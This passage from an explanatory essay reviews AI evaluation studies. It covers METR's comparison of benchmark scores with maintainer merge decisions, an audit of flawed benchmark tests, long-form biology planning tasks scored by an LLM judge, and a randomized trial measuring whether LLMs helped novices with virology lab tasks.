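METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. A forecaster can use the study to argue that the benchmark overstated how useful the models' code was, but not that usefulness improved more slowly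 than automated scores.

The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts might solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covers one harness and part of one benchmark, and newer models may do better.

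The software company could run a similar check on its own benchmark by mixing the model's fixes with fixes by its engineers, hiding who wrote them, and asking other engineers which they would accept. Reviewers would find it harder to recognise a colleague's fix if the faults were recent ones they hadn't worked on.

### One wrong rejection in 27

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such fixes for 27 tasks, and found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a fix good enough to merge. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks from the same benchmark.

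Much of the difference comes from which tasks they examined. OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. METR did not select its 31 fixes at random, but took them from a pilot and a later check. If some came from weaker models, those models may simply have been unable to fix the bug.

The studies also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests or descriptions could make a correct solution fail, while METR counted failed fixes that a maintainer would still merge. A fix can fail because the tests require a particular function name and also be too untidy to merge, in which case OpenAI would count the task but METR would not count the fix. Even among the AI fixes that passed the tests, maintainers would have merged only about 39%.

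A sample of 27 tasks is too small for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 1 of 27 runs from about 0.1% to 19%. If maintainers would merge 19% of the fixes that failed the tests, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. METR's main finding would still hold, but its check doesn't show that the benchmark's tests rarely reject good work.

### From biology questions to the laboratory

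Many evaluations of dangerous biological capabilities are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, for example, test knowledge and short tasks such as troubleshooting. Models have outscored experts on benchmarks of this kind. A high score doesn't establish that a model can help a novice in a laboratory, because the novice has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out the work by hand.

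The British AI Security Institute developed a method that falls between short questions and uplift studies with people. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue that short questions don't test whether a model can plan a whole experiment, and that experts write them without knowing whether real users would need the answers. They consider uplift studies the gold standard, but too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

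In a long-form task, the model writes full instructions for an experiment, such as making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. An LLM judge scores the instructions from 0 to 10. Each score requires everything the lower scores require, so instructions that lack one essential step can't make up for it with detail elsewhere. A score of 5 or more means the instructions could work. The judge also awards separate partial credit, which distinguishes nearly complete instructions from poor ones when both lack the same step.

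On the petunia task, the judge considered 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview workable. But experts who checked a small sample of the plans that the judge had passed lowered the scores of more than 70%. Often, a plan didn't name the specific piece of DNA for carrying the new gene into the plant, which the rubric required. The experts applied the rubric strictly, so some of those plans might have worked anyway. Pencharz and colleagues also doubt that written plans can stand in for help in a laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment failed.

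*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested such help directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

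The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with models making success either more than twice as likely or much less likely.

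The trial is more informative in percentage points. The interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 points worse with models to 7 points better, so the increase of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for is very unlikely for these participants and models. A small increase from a low base can still matter if many people try and one success could cause great harm.

The finer measures were more favourable to the LLMs. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these the completion rate was higher among people with LLMs. Those 21 results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that accounted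 for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that LLMs helped, depending on the task. A pooled analysis, which they designed after seeing the results, estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The records of what participants did suggest why high benchmark scores didn't lead to more completed work. The models could give useful instructions for growing cells, but when asked about assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Participants who used the models more didn't succeed more often at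 growing cells.

The biology benchmarks may still measure knowledge, but the trial is evidence against assuming that a model with expert-level answers will make a novice much more successful in the laboratory. The trial doesn't separate the models' limits from the participants' limited skill in using them, and four hours of training may not have been enough.

The trial can't show that current models are safe. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days, and models have improved since. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks, so its success rates don't estimate how often a real attempt would work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. A government assessing a newer model could repeat the trial and use the original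 results as a baseline, with enough participants or simple enough tasks for more than a handful of people to finish.
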